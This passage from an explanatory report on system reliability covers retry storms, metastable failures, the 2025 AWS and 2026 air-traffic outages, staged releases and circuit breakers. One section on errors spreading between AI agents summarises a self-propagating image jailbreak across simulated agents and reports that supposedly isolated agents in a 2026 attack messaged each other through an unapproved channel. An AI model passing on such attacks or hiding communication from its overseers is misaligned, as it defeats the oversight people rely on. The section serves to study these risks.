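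Google recommends retrying at only one layer, which cuts the 64 to four. A retry budget limits the damage further. Google's example allows a program 60 retries a minute, after which it reports failures without retrying. If retries could add at most 10 percent to the traffic at each of the three layers, the database would receive at most 1.1³ ≈ 1.33 times its normal load. The drawback is that some requests fail when another attempt would have succeeded. Programs should also wait longer after each failure and vary the wait at random, so that they don't all retry at once.

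A server can waste time on first attempts too. If a payment has already waited 50 milliseconds in a queue, the bank is no longer waiting for an answer, and screening it takes time from a payment that could still get one. Google's engineers therefore pass each request's original deadline along with it from program to program, and each program drops requests that have expired.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, attribute these failures to the order in which a server processes requests. They modelled a server that can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30, from clients that retry every four steps. The server recovered from a short surge, but after a longer one its backlog grew without limit because it kept answering retries of requests it had already served. Longer waits between retries fixed this in the model. So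 did a separate queue that let the server process original requests first, without making clients wait longer.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues regard load shedding, the usual remedy of rejecting part of the traffic, as treating a symptom. This is a good argument about design, but it is less useful during an outage, when a server without a separate queue can't acquire one in time and the operator still has to cut the load. They also describe a large gaming company whose system kept increasing and decreasing its number of active servers without settling. An alarm triggered only by slow responses could miss this kind of failure.

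### How often it happens

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports from large cloud providers and smaller companies. They looked for a temporary trigger, a mechanism that sustained the failure, and remedies typical of metastable failure, such as shedding load. They found 21 cases (22 according to their abstract), including four each at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Engineers' mistakes, such as a faulty configuration or an undetected bug, made up about 45 percent of the triggers. Surges in load appeared in about 35 percent of the incidents, and many incidents had more than one trigger. Retries sustained 11 of the 21 incidents. The median duration was between five and six hours for the 18 incidents where it was known. The longest, at IBM, lasted more than three days. Huang and colleagues' table includes one that lasted about ten minutes, although they put the shortest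 at an hour and a half.

These numbers come from failures bad enough to publish. A company that ends an overload in five minutes seldom writes a public report, so the typical metastable failure is probably shorter and milder than the typical case in the survey. Huang and colleagues describe a metastable failure at Twitter that set off internal alerts but came nowhere near an outage. The reports also varied in detail, and the researchers marked some cases as only plausible. The survey is good evidence that retries are a common cause, but it can't show how often metastable failures happen.

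It also describes repairs that made the next failure more likely. In 2014, storage servers in one of Amazon's databases overloaded a locking service with retries, then stopped retrying and stopped serving data. Engineers concluded that the servers should have kept retrying and changed them to do so. About a year later, a different Amazon database had a similar failure in which servers kept retrying. At Spotify, engineers responded to one overload by recording more detail about each failed request. During the next overload, the extra recording made every retry use more resources.

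### Predicting metastable failure

Engineers want to find such traps before customers do, but testing every combination of load, queue length and timeout on a real system takes too long. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) narrow the search with a series of models, each slower and more realistic than the one before. A mathematical model gives rough answers within seconds, a simulation takes minutes, and an emulator on real cloud machines takes hours. Only the most suspicious settings go on to a stress test of the actual service.

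The example is a server that can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. In the mathematical model, the system would probably get stuck beyond a tipping point of about 40 requests in the queue and at least 30 more waiting to retry. In the simulation, the load rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned to five. The server recovered when the queue had room for 35 requests, but with room for 150 it had still not recovered half an hour later.

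The difference comes from how long a full queue takes to clear. A full queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds, so every client has given up before its turn comes. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, so the server still finishes work that somebody wants. The longer queue therefore traps the system, even though it turns fewer requests away.

The predictions are approximate. The emulator reproduced the failure, but retries made up a 20 percent larger fraction of its requests than in the simulation, and Isaacs and colleagues had not yet found out why. They had simulated at most three services that depend on each other, and the mathematical model becomes less accurate as retries multiply. They say the models have little practical value until a test on the real system confirms them. Several of the researchers work at Amazon, which had a large failure of this type five months after they presented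 the paper.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

AWS has described how the outage of 19 and 20 October spread through its Northern Virginia region. It began with a race condition. Programs find the database DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address directory, using records that list the load balancers to contact. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for these records. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

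Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use. That night, one Enactor made this check and then met unusually long delays, which Amazon has not explained. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them everywhere. The first Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one, relying on a check that had been correct when made but was now out of date. The two payment programs that both read a total of zero made the same mistake.

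After finishing its work, the second Enactor ran an automatic clean-up that deleted plans many generations old, including the one the first Enactor had just put into use. This emptied the record at 23:48 Pacific time, removing every address for the database. The deletion also left the plans in an inconsistent state, which prevented all three Enactors from applying a new one, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. A rule against publishing an empty record or deleting a plan in use would probably have stopped the failure at this point. Amazon switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race and add protection against incorrect plans.

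The failure spread from DynamoDB to Amazon's EC2 service, which rents out virtual servers and depends on the database. EC2's manager programs keep a lease on each physical machine, which is a time-limited record that a manager is in charge of that machine. The managers renew the leases every few minutes with a check that uses DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the checks failed and the leases slowly expired. Virtual servers that were already running continued normally, but EC2 could not start new ones on machines without a lease.

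The metastable failure began when the database came back. At 02:25 the managers began renewing all the expired leases, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout put another attempt in the queue. The original trigger was gone, but these renewal attempts kept the system from recovering, much as in Isaacs and colleagues' long queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. At 04:14, after trying several other remedies, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting managers, which emptied their queues. By 05:28 every machine had a lease again. Amazon already tested this system at large scale, and after the outage it began building tests of the recovery process too.

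Next, a backlog overloaded Network Manager, a program that sends network settings to new virtual servers. Hours of delayed changes reached it at once. By 06:21 it was falling behind, and new servers were starting without working connections. The load balancers' health checks then removed healthy servers, as the last section described.

Those removals fed back into the earlier damage. From 07:04 they caused servers belonging to Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, to be terminated while EC2 was still having trouble starting replacements. Amazon held back Lambda's background jobs to keep capacity for requests that needed an immediate response. Network settings were arriving at normal speed by 10:36, and engineers lifted the last limits on starting servers at 13:50.

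Amazon runs its regions separately to contain failures like this one, but part of it spread to other regions through a hidden dependency. The Redshift data service in every region relied on Northern Virginia to look up user groups for one kind of account, so customers could not run queries with those accounts for an hour and a half.

The main outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours, more than four-fifths of it after engineers had restored the database's address. The payment service would face a smaller version of the same problem. If it were down for ten minutes and banks then sent all six million payments again, it would need 50 minutes to clear them with its spare capacity of 2,000 payments a second. If it processed payments strictly in order of arrival, every new customer in that time would wait behind old requests and miss the 50-millisecond deadline. It should serve new payments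 first and use only spare capacity for the backlog. Amazon plans something similar for Network Manager, which will accept less new work as its queue grows.

### The US air traffic failure of November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, a technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, replaced a section of copper wire with optical fibre on the network that carries radar and voice signals for US air traffic control. The work included installing a device that translates between the network's old and new parts. Soon after the technician switched it on, the device began sending connection requests, about 1,000 every four to five seconds according to Burke (2026) in *L3Harris Technologies*.

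That is 200 to 250 a second, about a fortieth of the payment service's normal traffic, but it destabilized the older equipment. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that trouble spread from about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time across 17 of the 22 en-route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude. Controllers' radar and radio signals came and went on backup lines as well as primary ones, so the flood caused a common-mode failure. The government stopped departures nationwide, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m.

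Officials said that at least 68 earlier installations of these devices had caused no problems. That record rules out only a failure probability above about 4.3 percent, as calculated in an earlier section. The record may also be weaker than it sounds, because ABC News' *FAA leader to face Congress* (2026) reports that a device installed in Texas a few weeks earlier also malfunctioned. If officials counted that device among the 68, one of the installations they considered trouble-free contained a dormant fault.

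The three organizations involved explain the failure differently. Bryan Bedford, who heads the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told Congress that the preliminary cause was a "bad installation". A fault in the main fibre line prevented the router from configuring itself properly, and it flooded the network, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). Bedford also described a design flaw that nobody had noticed until three elements coincided.

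The contractor L3Harris (2026), which owns and maintains the network, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre. It has asked the router manufacturer, which it does not name, for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which makes the new device, says that the device is not a router, that it worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it, and that nobody has asked HPE for the software change. Burke asked Cisco, which made the older routers, whether it was supplying the change, but got no reply.

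These accounts disagree more about blame than about events. A device can follow its configuration exactly when that configuration is wrong for a faulty line, and its requests can then expose a weakness in other equipment. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, each party points to a different fault in the same chain. None of the parties has publicly explained why the network let connection requests from one site in Arkansas disturb most of the country's centres. Whichever account is right, limiting requests from each site might have kept the trouble local.

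The reported numbers of flights also differ. Burke counts nearly 10,000 cancellations and hundreds of thousands of affected passengers. CNA's *L3Harris blames router 'incompatibility' in US ground stop* (2026) gives more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million passengers, and The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) adds that the disruption lasted three days. The larger figure almost certainly includes delayed flights, so the best reading is about 10,000 cancellations among 18,000 disrupted flights. The passenger counts fit this reading, since CNA's figures imply about 83 passengers per flight, and at that rate 10,000 cancellations would affect some 830,000 people, which matches Burke's description.

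### Errors passed between AI agents

An engineer can work out from the retry settings how many queries one purchase may cause. There is no equivalent calculation for how far a mistake may spread among AI agents, because the agents mostly pass each other ordinary text, in which a false statement looks just like a true one.

The branching model is still a rough guide. Suppose an agent puts a false claim in a report that five other agents read, and each has an 18 percent chance of repeating it in its own report. *R* is then 5 × 0.18 = 0.9, and the claim ends up in ten reports on average. A checker that catches half of all false claims lowers *R* to 0.45 and the average to 1.8 reports. With ten readers per report and no checker, *R* is 1.8, and the claim can spread through the whole group.

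In *Agent Smith* (2024), Xiangming Gu and colleagues simulated a deliberate attack on a million agents that could read images and chatted in random pairs. They gave one agent an image designed to make any agent that retrieved it misbehave and pass it on. Almost all the agents were infected after 27 to 31 rounds of chat. The minimum possible was 20 rounds, because the number of infected agents could at most double each round. Ordinary mistakes should spread much more slowly, since nobody has designed them to spread.

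How a team of agents is organized affects how much damage one faulty agent does. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025), Jen-tse Huang and colleagues sabotaged agents in small teams that wrote code, solved mathematics problems, translated text and judged writing. They either rewrote an agent's instructions so it made mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. Performance fell by 5.5 percent in teams where one agent supervised two others who also talked to each other. In the other two arrangements, a chain and a group of equals, it fell by 10.5 and 23.7 percent.

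Yubin Kim and colleagues also found an advantage for supervision in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 configurations. Relative to a single agent, agents that worked separately and had their results combined without checking amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them by a factor of 4.4. These factors can't refer to the share of tasks failed, because single agents already failed many of the tasks and no share can exceed 100 percent. The separate agents also didn't communicate, so the larger factor reflects a lack of checking rather than errors spreading between agents.

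A supervisor built on a similar model may miss the same errors as the agents it supervises. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random errors would match a third of the time if each question had four options. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. The checker in the branching example, which catches half of all false claims, could therefore catch far fewer of the false claims that agents are most likely to believe.

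Agents can also fail to act on a problem they have seen. In "Aligning AI Teams", Srinivasan and colleagues (November 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks and traced why the teams could act less safely. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead or having a coordinator publish a safety specification reliably helped, but group chats and mutual criticism did not. Each check therefore needs a named owner, and more communication between agents is not a dependable substitute.

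All these experiments assume that the researchers know which agents can communicate. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that supposedly isolated agents involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had been exchanging messages through an unapproved channel. An operator who estimates *R* from the intended connections alone could greatly underestimate it, so operators should also check the agents' actual network traffic and shared files.

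## Releasing changes in stages and rehearsing failures

Many of the failures described so far began when somebody changed a working system. For example, Cloudflare altered a database permission, and a technician in Arkansas switched on a new network device. In a staged release, operators apply a change to a small part of the system first and extend it further only if checks pass.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the company already released new versions of its software. A new version first handles the traffic of Cloudflare's own employees, then that of a growing percentage of customers, starting with those on free plans. The team that owns each service decides in advance which measurements count as success or failure, how the release will proceed and what to do if a step fails. If a measurement indicates failure, software restores the old version without waiting for a person.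 In the formula for wrong decisions, *W* = *r* × *p* × *T*, staging reduces the rate *r* at which the new version makes decisions, and automatic rollback reduces the response time *T*.

### How large the first group must be

Suppose a new version of the payment service mishandles one payment in 100,000. By the 3/*p* rule, the first group of servers to run it must process 300,000 payments for a 95 percent chance of at least one failure. Each of the service's 100 servers handles 100 payments a second, so a group of one would take 50 minutes. Ten servers would take five minutes, and one server running the new version on a tenth of its traffic would take more than eight hours.

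With a fault this rare, about three customers suffer in those 300,000 payments whether the group is large or small. Group size matters much more for severe faults. If the new version spoils every payment and rollback takes a minute, the service makes 600,000 wrong decisions when every server has the new version, but 6,000 when only one does. It therefore makes sense to start with a tiny group and enlarge it as the worst faults become less likely. A release over six hours might look like this:

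| Share of traffic | Time | Payments | Rarest fault it would probably reveal | Wrong decisions if every payment fails for a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 minutes | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 600 |
| 1% | 50 minutes | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 6,000 |
| 10% | 1 hour | 3.6 million | 1 in 1.2 million | 60,000 |
| 50% | 4 hours | 72 million | 1 in 24 million | 300,000 |

The table assumes that any failure is obviously the new version's fault. In practice some payments fail anyway. If one in 10,000 already times out for ordinary reasons, the new fault raises the failure rate by only a tenth. Let *b* be the background rate and *δ* the increase. To keep the chances of a false alarm and of a missed fault at 5 percent each, the first group needs about

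*n* = 2.7 × (√*b* + √(*b* + *δ*))² / *δ*²

payments. Here that is 11.4 million, which takes one server about 32 hours instead of 50 minutes. The formula also treats the background rate as known exactly. A freshly restarted server often behaves differently from one that has run for weeks, so the fairest comparison is with a server that restarts at the same moment on the old version. Using just one such server nearly doubles the wait.

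Narrower measurements can shorten the wait. If the fault affects only refunds, which make up 1 percent of payments, it causes one refund in 1,000 to fail. The failure rate among refunds rises elevenfold, which the operator could detect from one server in about an hour and a half. But every extra measurement adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent measurements, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, 64 percent of harmless releases would fail at least one check. The operator therefore has to make each threshold stricter, which lengthens the wait again.

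### Faults that pass every stage

Some faults appear only at full load, in an unusual configuration, or after a delay. The Microsoft outage of 12 November 2026 had elements of all three. Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, on the cause. In July the company began rolling out a software change to the gateway servers that connect users to its email service, Exchange Online. The change ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

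It contained a defect that, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), existed only in a configuration used by Exchange Online, not in standard Windows. The defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft had tested mainly on less powerful machines in its laboratories, with a different mix of traffic.

North American use then reached its daily peak while nearly 14 percent of the gateway's server capacity was out of service, which by itself raises the load on the remaining servers by about 16 percent. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had also moved to the same gateway about 15 hours earlier. Microsoft says this combination is normal and that the gateway would have handled the load without the defect. Instead, servers stopped responding and their load moved to the others. At the worst point, more than 80 percent were unresponsive.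 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) reports that the outage lasted just under 24 hours.

Lamanna said the usual rollback tools also could not quickly revert a change several months old, so engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier behaviour.

The payment service's operator could narrow each of these gaps. To test load, it could send the first server extra payments until it handles 120 a second, its limit. This still wouldn't test the shared account database, which is under the new version's full load only when every server runs that version. To test different server configurations, the operator should choose the first group deliberately. If two of the 100 servers have a new type of processor, a random group of ten has an 81 percent chance of including neither.

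Delayed faults are the hardest to catch. Suppose a new version is released to 100 servers over six hours, and it leaks one megabyte of memory a minute. If each server has 16,000 megabytes to spare, the first fails after about 11 days and the other 99 fail within the next six hours. Keeping a few servers on the old version for a month would leave those servers running, but engineers would have to maintain both versions during that month.

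### Changes that lose value if they wait

A six-hour release is too slow for some changes. Suppose thieves are using a new method that costs $10,000 an hour, and engineers have written a rule to stop it. Releasing the rule in stages over six hours costs $60,000. Releasing it everywhere at once avoids that cost, but there may be a one in 1,000 chance that the rule stops every payment. On the figures used earlier, a ten-minute failure would cost shops $15 million, or $15,000 on average per release, so skipping the stages is cheaper. If the failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, as long as Cloudflare says the significant failures lasted in its November 2025 outage, the average cost would be $195,000 and staging would be cheaper.

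The operator could test a new rule on 0.1 percent of traffic for ten minutes, rather than for six hours or not at all. This would allow about $1,700 of extra theft and catch almost any rule that stops payments outright. Rarer faults would still get through, but a rule that wrongly refuses one payment in 100,000 does little harm in the hours before someone corrects it.

Cloudflare faced this choice in both of its late 2025 outages. It released software in stages, but a configuration change reached 90 percent of its servers within seconds. Both changes were urgent. The November change was one of its frequent updates to bot-detection data, which soon go out of date. The December change was part of a rush to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The outage it caused affected 28 percent of the applications behind Cloudflare's network. In its "Fail Small"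 plan of December 2025, the company still concluded that near-instant release is often useful but rarely necessary, and promised to put configuration through the same stages as software by the end of March.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that the work was complete. A new component called Snapstone packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the results and reverses the change if something goes wrong. The plan had promised to cover all production systems, but Cloudflare now says internal changes go out progressively "in most cases". It has also begun dividing its services into separate copies for different groups of customers. Its system for running customers' programs has one copy for free customers only, which gets updates first and most often, while the most critical copies get them more slowly. More than 50 releases of that system started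 in a single week.

Releasing changes in stages, starting with free customers, limits how many customers a bad change can reach. But it gives free customers more than their share of the risk and delays the discovery of faults in features that only paying customers use. Cloudflare says the November change would now affect at most a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement about a failure it already understands.

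One of the plan's own changes caused an outage before the work was finished. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how engineers automated the risky manual job of removing blocks of internet addresses that customers had brought with them. The automatic task requested a list of blocks awaiting deletion but left the value of that filter empty, so the server returned every customer-owned block and the task started deleting them. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks.

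The task worked through its list gradually, so three-quarters of the blocks were still in service when it was stopped. At the same pace it would have withdrawn them all in a little over three hours. But stopping the task didn't restore what it had deleted. Many customers could restore their own addresses through Cloudflare's control panel, but about 300 blocks had also lost their settings, and engineers didn't finish restoring them until 23:03, about five hours after the first withdrawals. Rollback restores the old program but not the data that the new one has changed. Rolling back the payment service would not recover money from payments already approved.

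Cloudflare had tested removals requested by customers, but not a task that made removals on its own. The data in its test environment were also too unrealistic to expose the mistake.

### Breaking components on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of a system to find out whether the rest recovers. A staged release tests a new version only under the conditions that occur during the release, which probably won't include a database failure. Netflix made fault injection well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond.

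An exercise starts with a prediction that could turn out wrong. For the payment service, engineers might predict that a server that loses contact with the account database will switch to a backup copy within two seconds and leave fewer than one payment in 1,000 unanswered over the next five minutes. They break the connection for one server only and compare it with an untouched one. They also set a rule for stopping early, such as when 5 percent of the server's payments in any ten seconds go unanswered.

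If everything goes wrong and the exercise stops after ten seconds, the service loses 1,000 payments, which costs shops $2,500 in profit. A ten-minute outage of the whole service costs $15 million. Leaving aside staff time, the exercise is worthwhile if it has more than one chance in 6,000 of preventing such an outage. Engineers should still try the exercise on a test copy first, because a mistake in it could break the database for everyone.

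Much of the value of rehearsing failures comes from running code that otherwise almost never runs, especially error handlers like those behind most of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied.

In September 2014, Amazon restarted about a tenth of the servers it rents out to install an urgent security patch. Netflix reported that 218 of its more than 2,700 Cassandra database servers restarted and 22 of them failed to come back, but its service stayed up, which it credited partly to its practice with Chaos Monkey. On 4 October 2021, a faulty maintenance command cut the links between Facebook's data centers and took its services offline for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, wrote that drills in which staff shut down whole data centers had taught them how to restore service without causing more crashes. But they had never rehearsed losing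 the network that joined all the data centers.

Both are companies' accounts of their own practice, and neither can show what would have happened without the drills. They are fair evidence that rehearsal speeds up recovery from failures like the rehearsed ones, but they don't show how many outages it prevents.

Small exercises also miss failures that depend on size. When one server loses its database connection, it sends only 1 percent of the retries that the whole fleet would send, so the exercise can't set off the self-sustaining overloads described in the last section. Injected faults tend to be clear-cut, such as a server stopping, whereas real components often slow down or return wrong data. Engineers also inject only the faults they think of, and few would have thought to combine a reduced gateway, redirected Teams traffic and a daily peak, since Microsoft regarded all three as normal.

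Staff need to rehearse for failures too. During Cloudflare's 2025 outages, its staff had trouble reaching their repair tools, which sat behind the company's own security products. Only a handful of people had emergency access. Cloudflare has since built backup ways into 18 important services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 staff took part in a drill that used them.

### Restarting from a full stop

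A restart exposes a system to conditions that never occur in normal operation. Amazon had no established procedure for its overloaded server managers in October 2025, and Microsoft's automatic recovery was not designed for a failure this broad. As soon as Microsoft's servers came back, waiting traffic overwhelmed them. Engineers had to take groups of servers out of service, sometimes more than half of a region at once, and repair and restart them before restoring traffic.

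The payment service would meet a similar problem if it kept recent account records in a cache. Suppose each payment needs one record, the cache normally supplies 90 percent of them, and the database can supply 3,000 a second. At 10,000 payments a second, the database normally supplies only 1,000. After a full stop the cache is empty, so all 10,000 requests go to the database, more than three times what it can handle. If *h* is the share of records that the cache supplies, the service can safely accept

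3,000 / (1 − *h*)

payments a second. It should therefore reopen to 30 percent of its traffic, move to 60 percent when the cache supplies half the records, and reopen fully at 70 percent. An operator who has never rehearsed this would have to work it out during an outage, and might discover only then that the service has no control for accepting 30 percent of its traffic.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) staggered the arrival of its staff during a network restart in November 2026 because logging in put more strain on the recovering network than anything else, Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*.

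Stopping a live payment service to practise a restart is hard to justify, so the operator would have to rehearse on a full-size copy with simulated traffic, or stop one region at a quiet hour while others cover for it. A full-size copy is expensive, and a restart at a quiet hour is tested under less load than it could face in a real outage. But without either rehearsal, nobody knows how long a restart takes, which matters to anyone deciding whether to use a kill switch.

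### The outages of November 2026

The NSA's trouble was one of at least seven outages at large US organizations in six days.

| Date | Organization | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace services | Defect in a July change, exposed by load |
| 13 November | FAA | Air traffic control network | Trouble with a newly installed device |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Bank balances and transfers | Software bug |
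| 16 November | United Airlines | Internal flight applications | Technical issue |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, music and support | Internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Customer logins | Technical issue |
| 17 November | NSA | Classified internal network | Maintenance |

Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report most of these causes in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, though they date the Microsoft outage a day earlier than Microsoft does. They also report that the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or came from a cyberattack. Matishak (2026) reports in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* that the FBI's deputy director told Congress the same on 18 November. Officials had been less consistent before that, with Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, suggesting on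 television that AI might be responsible.

Officials tied only the NSA's outage to a specific security patch. In October, organizations had received an urgent warning about flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the patching that followed had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted three days. On the second day, it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw behind the NSA's patch.

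Hurried patching is the official explanation for one outage and a possible one for a few others, but it doesn't fit the two largest. The claim that it explains the whole run of outages is an inference. Clayton made that claim in an interview that Deutscher (2026) describes in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, saying that companies were patching on a much larger scale than before. Senator Mark Warner made a similar argument in eNCA's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026), and Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reports that banks did too. But Microsoft's change was made in July, and the company said AI had not caused its outage. The air traffic failure began with the replacement of copper wire. JPMorgan Chase blamed a bug, and Apple an update, without saying whether either involved a security fix.

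The number of outages may not have been unusual. In *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, Whittaker (2026) points out that Microsoft had a longer outage in September that attracted less attention, and blames decades of neglected maintenance. If 200 organizations are prominent enough to make the news and each independently has one such outage a year, about one week in ten will contain seven or more. If only 50 are, such a week should occur less than once a century. Whether seven outages in a week is unusual therefore depends on how many similar failures go unreported in ordinary weeks.

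The arithmetic behind the inference about patching is still sound. An organization that installs ten patches a month, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, can expect an outage about every eight years. At 50 patches a month, the interval is 20 months. If haste also doubles the risk of each patch, it falls to ten months. Delaying the patches would leave known flaws open to attackers, so the better remedy is usually to keep a short first stage, even for urgent fixes, and to include a restart in it, because the NSA's systems failed when they were restarted.

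## Setting circuit breakers and rate limits

A change can pass every stage of its release and still fail months later, when nobody is watching it. A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that pauses or limits activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. It can respond in a fraction of a second because it does not have to wait for a diagnosis or for a person to act. But a breaker can also stop a healthy system, and many breakers acting at once can spread a failure.

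### The three states of a software breaker

Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* (2007) made circuit breakers popular with programmers. In software, a breaker sits between a program and something the program depends on. For example, each of the payment service's 100 servers sends about 100 requests a second to the account database. While a server's breaker is closed, every request passes and the breaker counts failures. If more than half the requests in the last ten seconds have failed, the breaker opens. The server then stops contacting the database and uses a simple rule, approving small payments and refusing large ones. After five seconds the breaker becomes half-open and lets five trial requests through. If they all succeed it closes, and if any fails it opens for another five seconds. (As in an electrical circuit, "closed" means that the current flows.)

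When all 100 breakers are open, the database receives about 100 trial requests a second instead of 10,000, which gives it a chance to recover. The breakers also suppress the retries that would otherwise multiply the load.

If the database stops completely, it takes five seconds for failures to make up half of the last ten seconds' requests, and by then 50,000 payments have gone wrong. Measuring over one second would reduce that to 5,000, but the breakers would open whenever the database paused for slightly more than half a second.

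Circuit breakers work poorly when only part of a system fails. Suppose the database divides its customer records into 20 equal parts and one part fails, so that about 5 percent of requests fail. A breaker set to open at a 50 percent failure rate never opens, while one set at 4 percent cuts off the 95 percent of customers whose records are fine. Marc Brooker, an Amazon engineer, raised this objection in 2022. The servers could have a separate breaker for each part, but their programmers would have to know how the database is divided and keep up with any changes.

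### Rate limits, load shedding and caps on removal

A rate limit restricts how much one source may send. The usual method is a token bucket. Suppose a bank's bucket holds up to 1,000 tokens and gains 500 a second, and each payment uses one. The bank can send a burst of 1,000 after a quiet spell, but in any *t* seconds it can send at most 1,000 + 500*t* payments.

Limits on individual sources can still allow a total that exceeds capacity. If 40 banks may each send 500 payments a second, together they can send 20,000 to a service that can handle 12,000. Cutting each bank to 300 would keep the total within capacity, but the service would then refuse payments from a busy bank even when other banks weren't using their full share. Google makes a similar criticism of simple rate limits, and says they often don't account for the overall health of the service and so may not stop a failure that has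 already begun. Similarly, a thousand AI agents that may each spend $100 a day can together spend $100,000 a day.

Load shedding means refusing work according to how busy the server is. One of Google's methods is to refuse new requests once a server has a certain number unfinished. The payment service can calculate this limit from its 50-millisecond deadline. A server that finishes 120 payments a second completes six in that time, so a seventh would finish after about 58 milliseconds. The server should refuse the seventh at once, which takes almost no work, so that the bank can apply its own fallback.

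A server can also do less work per request, for example by using the simple rule instead of the fraud model. Google's engineers warn that rarely used code often fails when it's needed. They recommend regularly running a few servers close to overload so that this code gets used, and having a quick way to turn it off.

Another limit applies to the automation itself, like Amazon's new cap on how much capacity a load balancer can remove. Suppose a health checker reports that 30 of the payment service's 100 servers are broken. If it removes all 30, the other 70 can handle 8,400 payments a second, so the service must refuse 16 percent of its traffic, and without load shedding it may collapse. If a cap allows it to remove only ten, 90 servers stay in use. About 22 percent of payments then fail if the reports are right, because 20 of the 90 are broken, and none fail if the reports are wrong. On these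 figures, the cap is better if the chance that the checker is wrong exceeds 28 percent, which is quite likely when 30 servers fail their checks in the same minute.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a fault makes the service send refunds that nobody requested, much as Knight Capital's router sent unwanted orders. Genuine refunds average 6,000 a minute, at $50 each. A breaker counts the refunds sent in the past minute and stops all refunds when the count reaches a limit.

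If the limit is too low, an ordinary busy minute will trip the breaker. We assume that the genuine count follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 600, and that each false trip costs $5,000 in staff time and complaints. The count already includes about 6,000 genuine refunds, so a sudden fault trips the breaker after sending a number of false refunds equal to the limit minus 6,000. The last column is based on one such fault a year.

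| Limit per minute | False trips a year | Loss before the breaker trips | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,800 | 710 | $90,000 | $3.6 million |
| 8,400 | 17 | $120,000 | $203,000 |
| 9,000 | 1 in 7 years | $150,000 | $151,000 |
| 9,600 | 1 in 1,900 years | $180,000 | $180,000 |

Each step up in the limit reduces false trips at least fortyfold but adds only $30,000 to the loss from a fault, so the best limit is well above normal traffic. Of the four limits, 9,000 is the cheapest unless such faults happen about three times a year or more, in which case 8,400 is cheaper.

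Bell curves underestimate extreme events, though. One cancelled concert could produce 20,000 genuine refunds in a minute. Before switching the breaker on, the operator should run a year of past records through it and count how often it would have tripped.

The table also assumes that the breaker acts instantly. If the fault sends 10,000 refunds a second and the breaker takes one second to respond, another $500,000 goes out, more than three times the loss at the 9,000 limit. The program that sends refunds should therefore check the count before releasing each one.

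A slower fault could do more damage. If it adds 1,000 refunds a minute, the count averages 7,000 and will probably stay below 9,000 for more than a day, while the fault costs $3 million an hour. A second breaker that limits refunds to 414,000 an hour, 15 percent above normal, would catch the fault after about 54 minutes, when it had cost $2.7 million. The operator still needs the first breaker, with its shorter window, to catch sudden faults.

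### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

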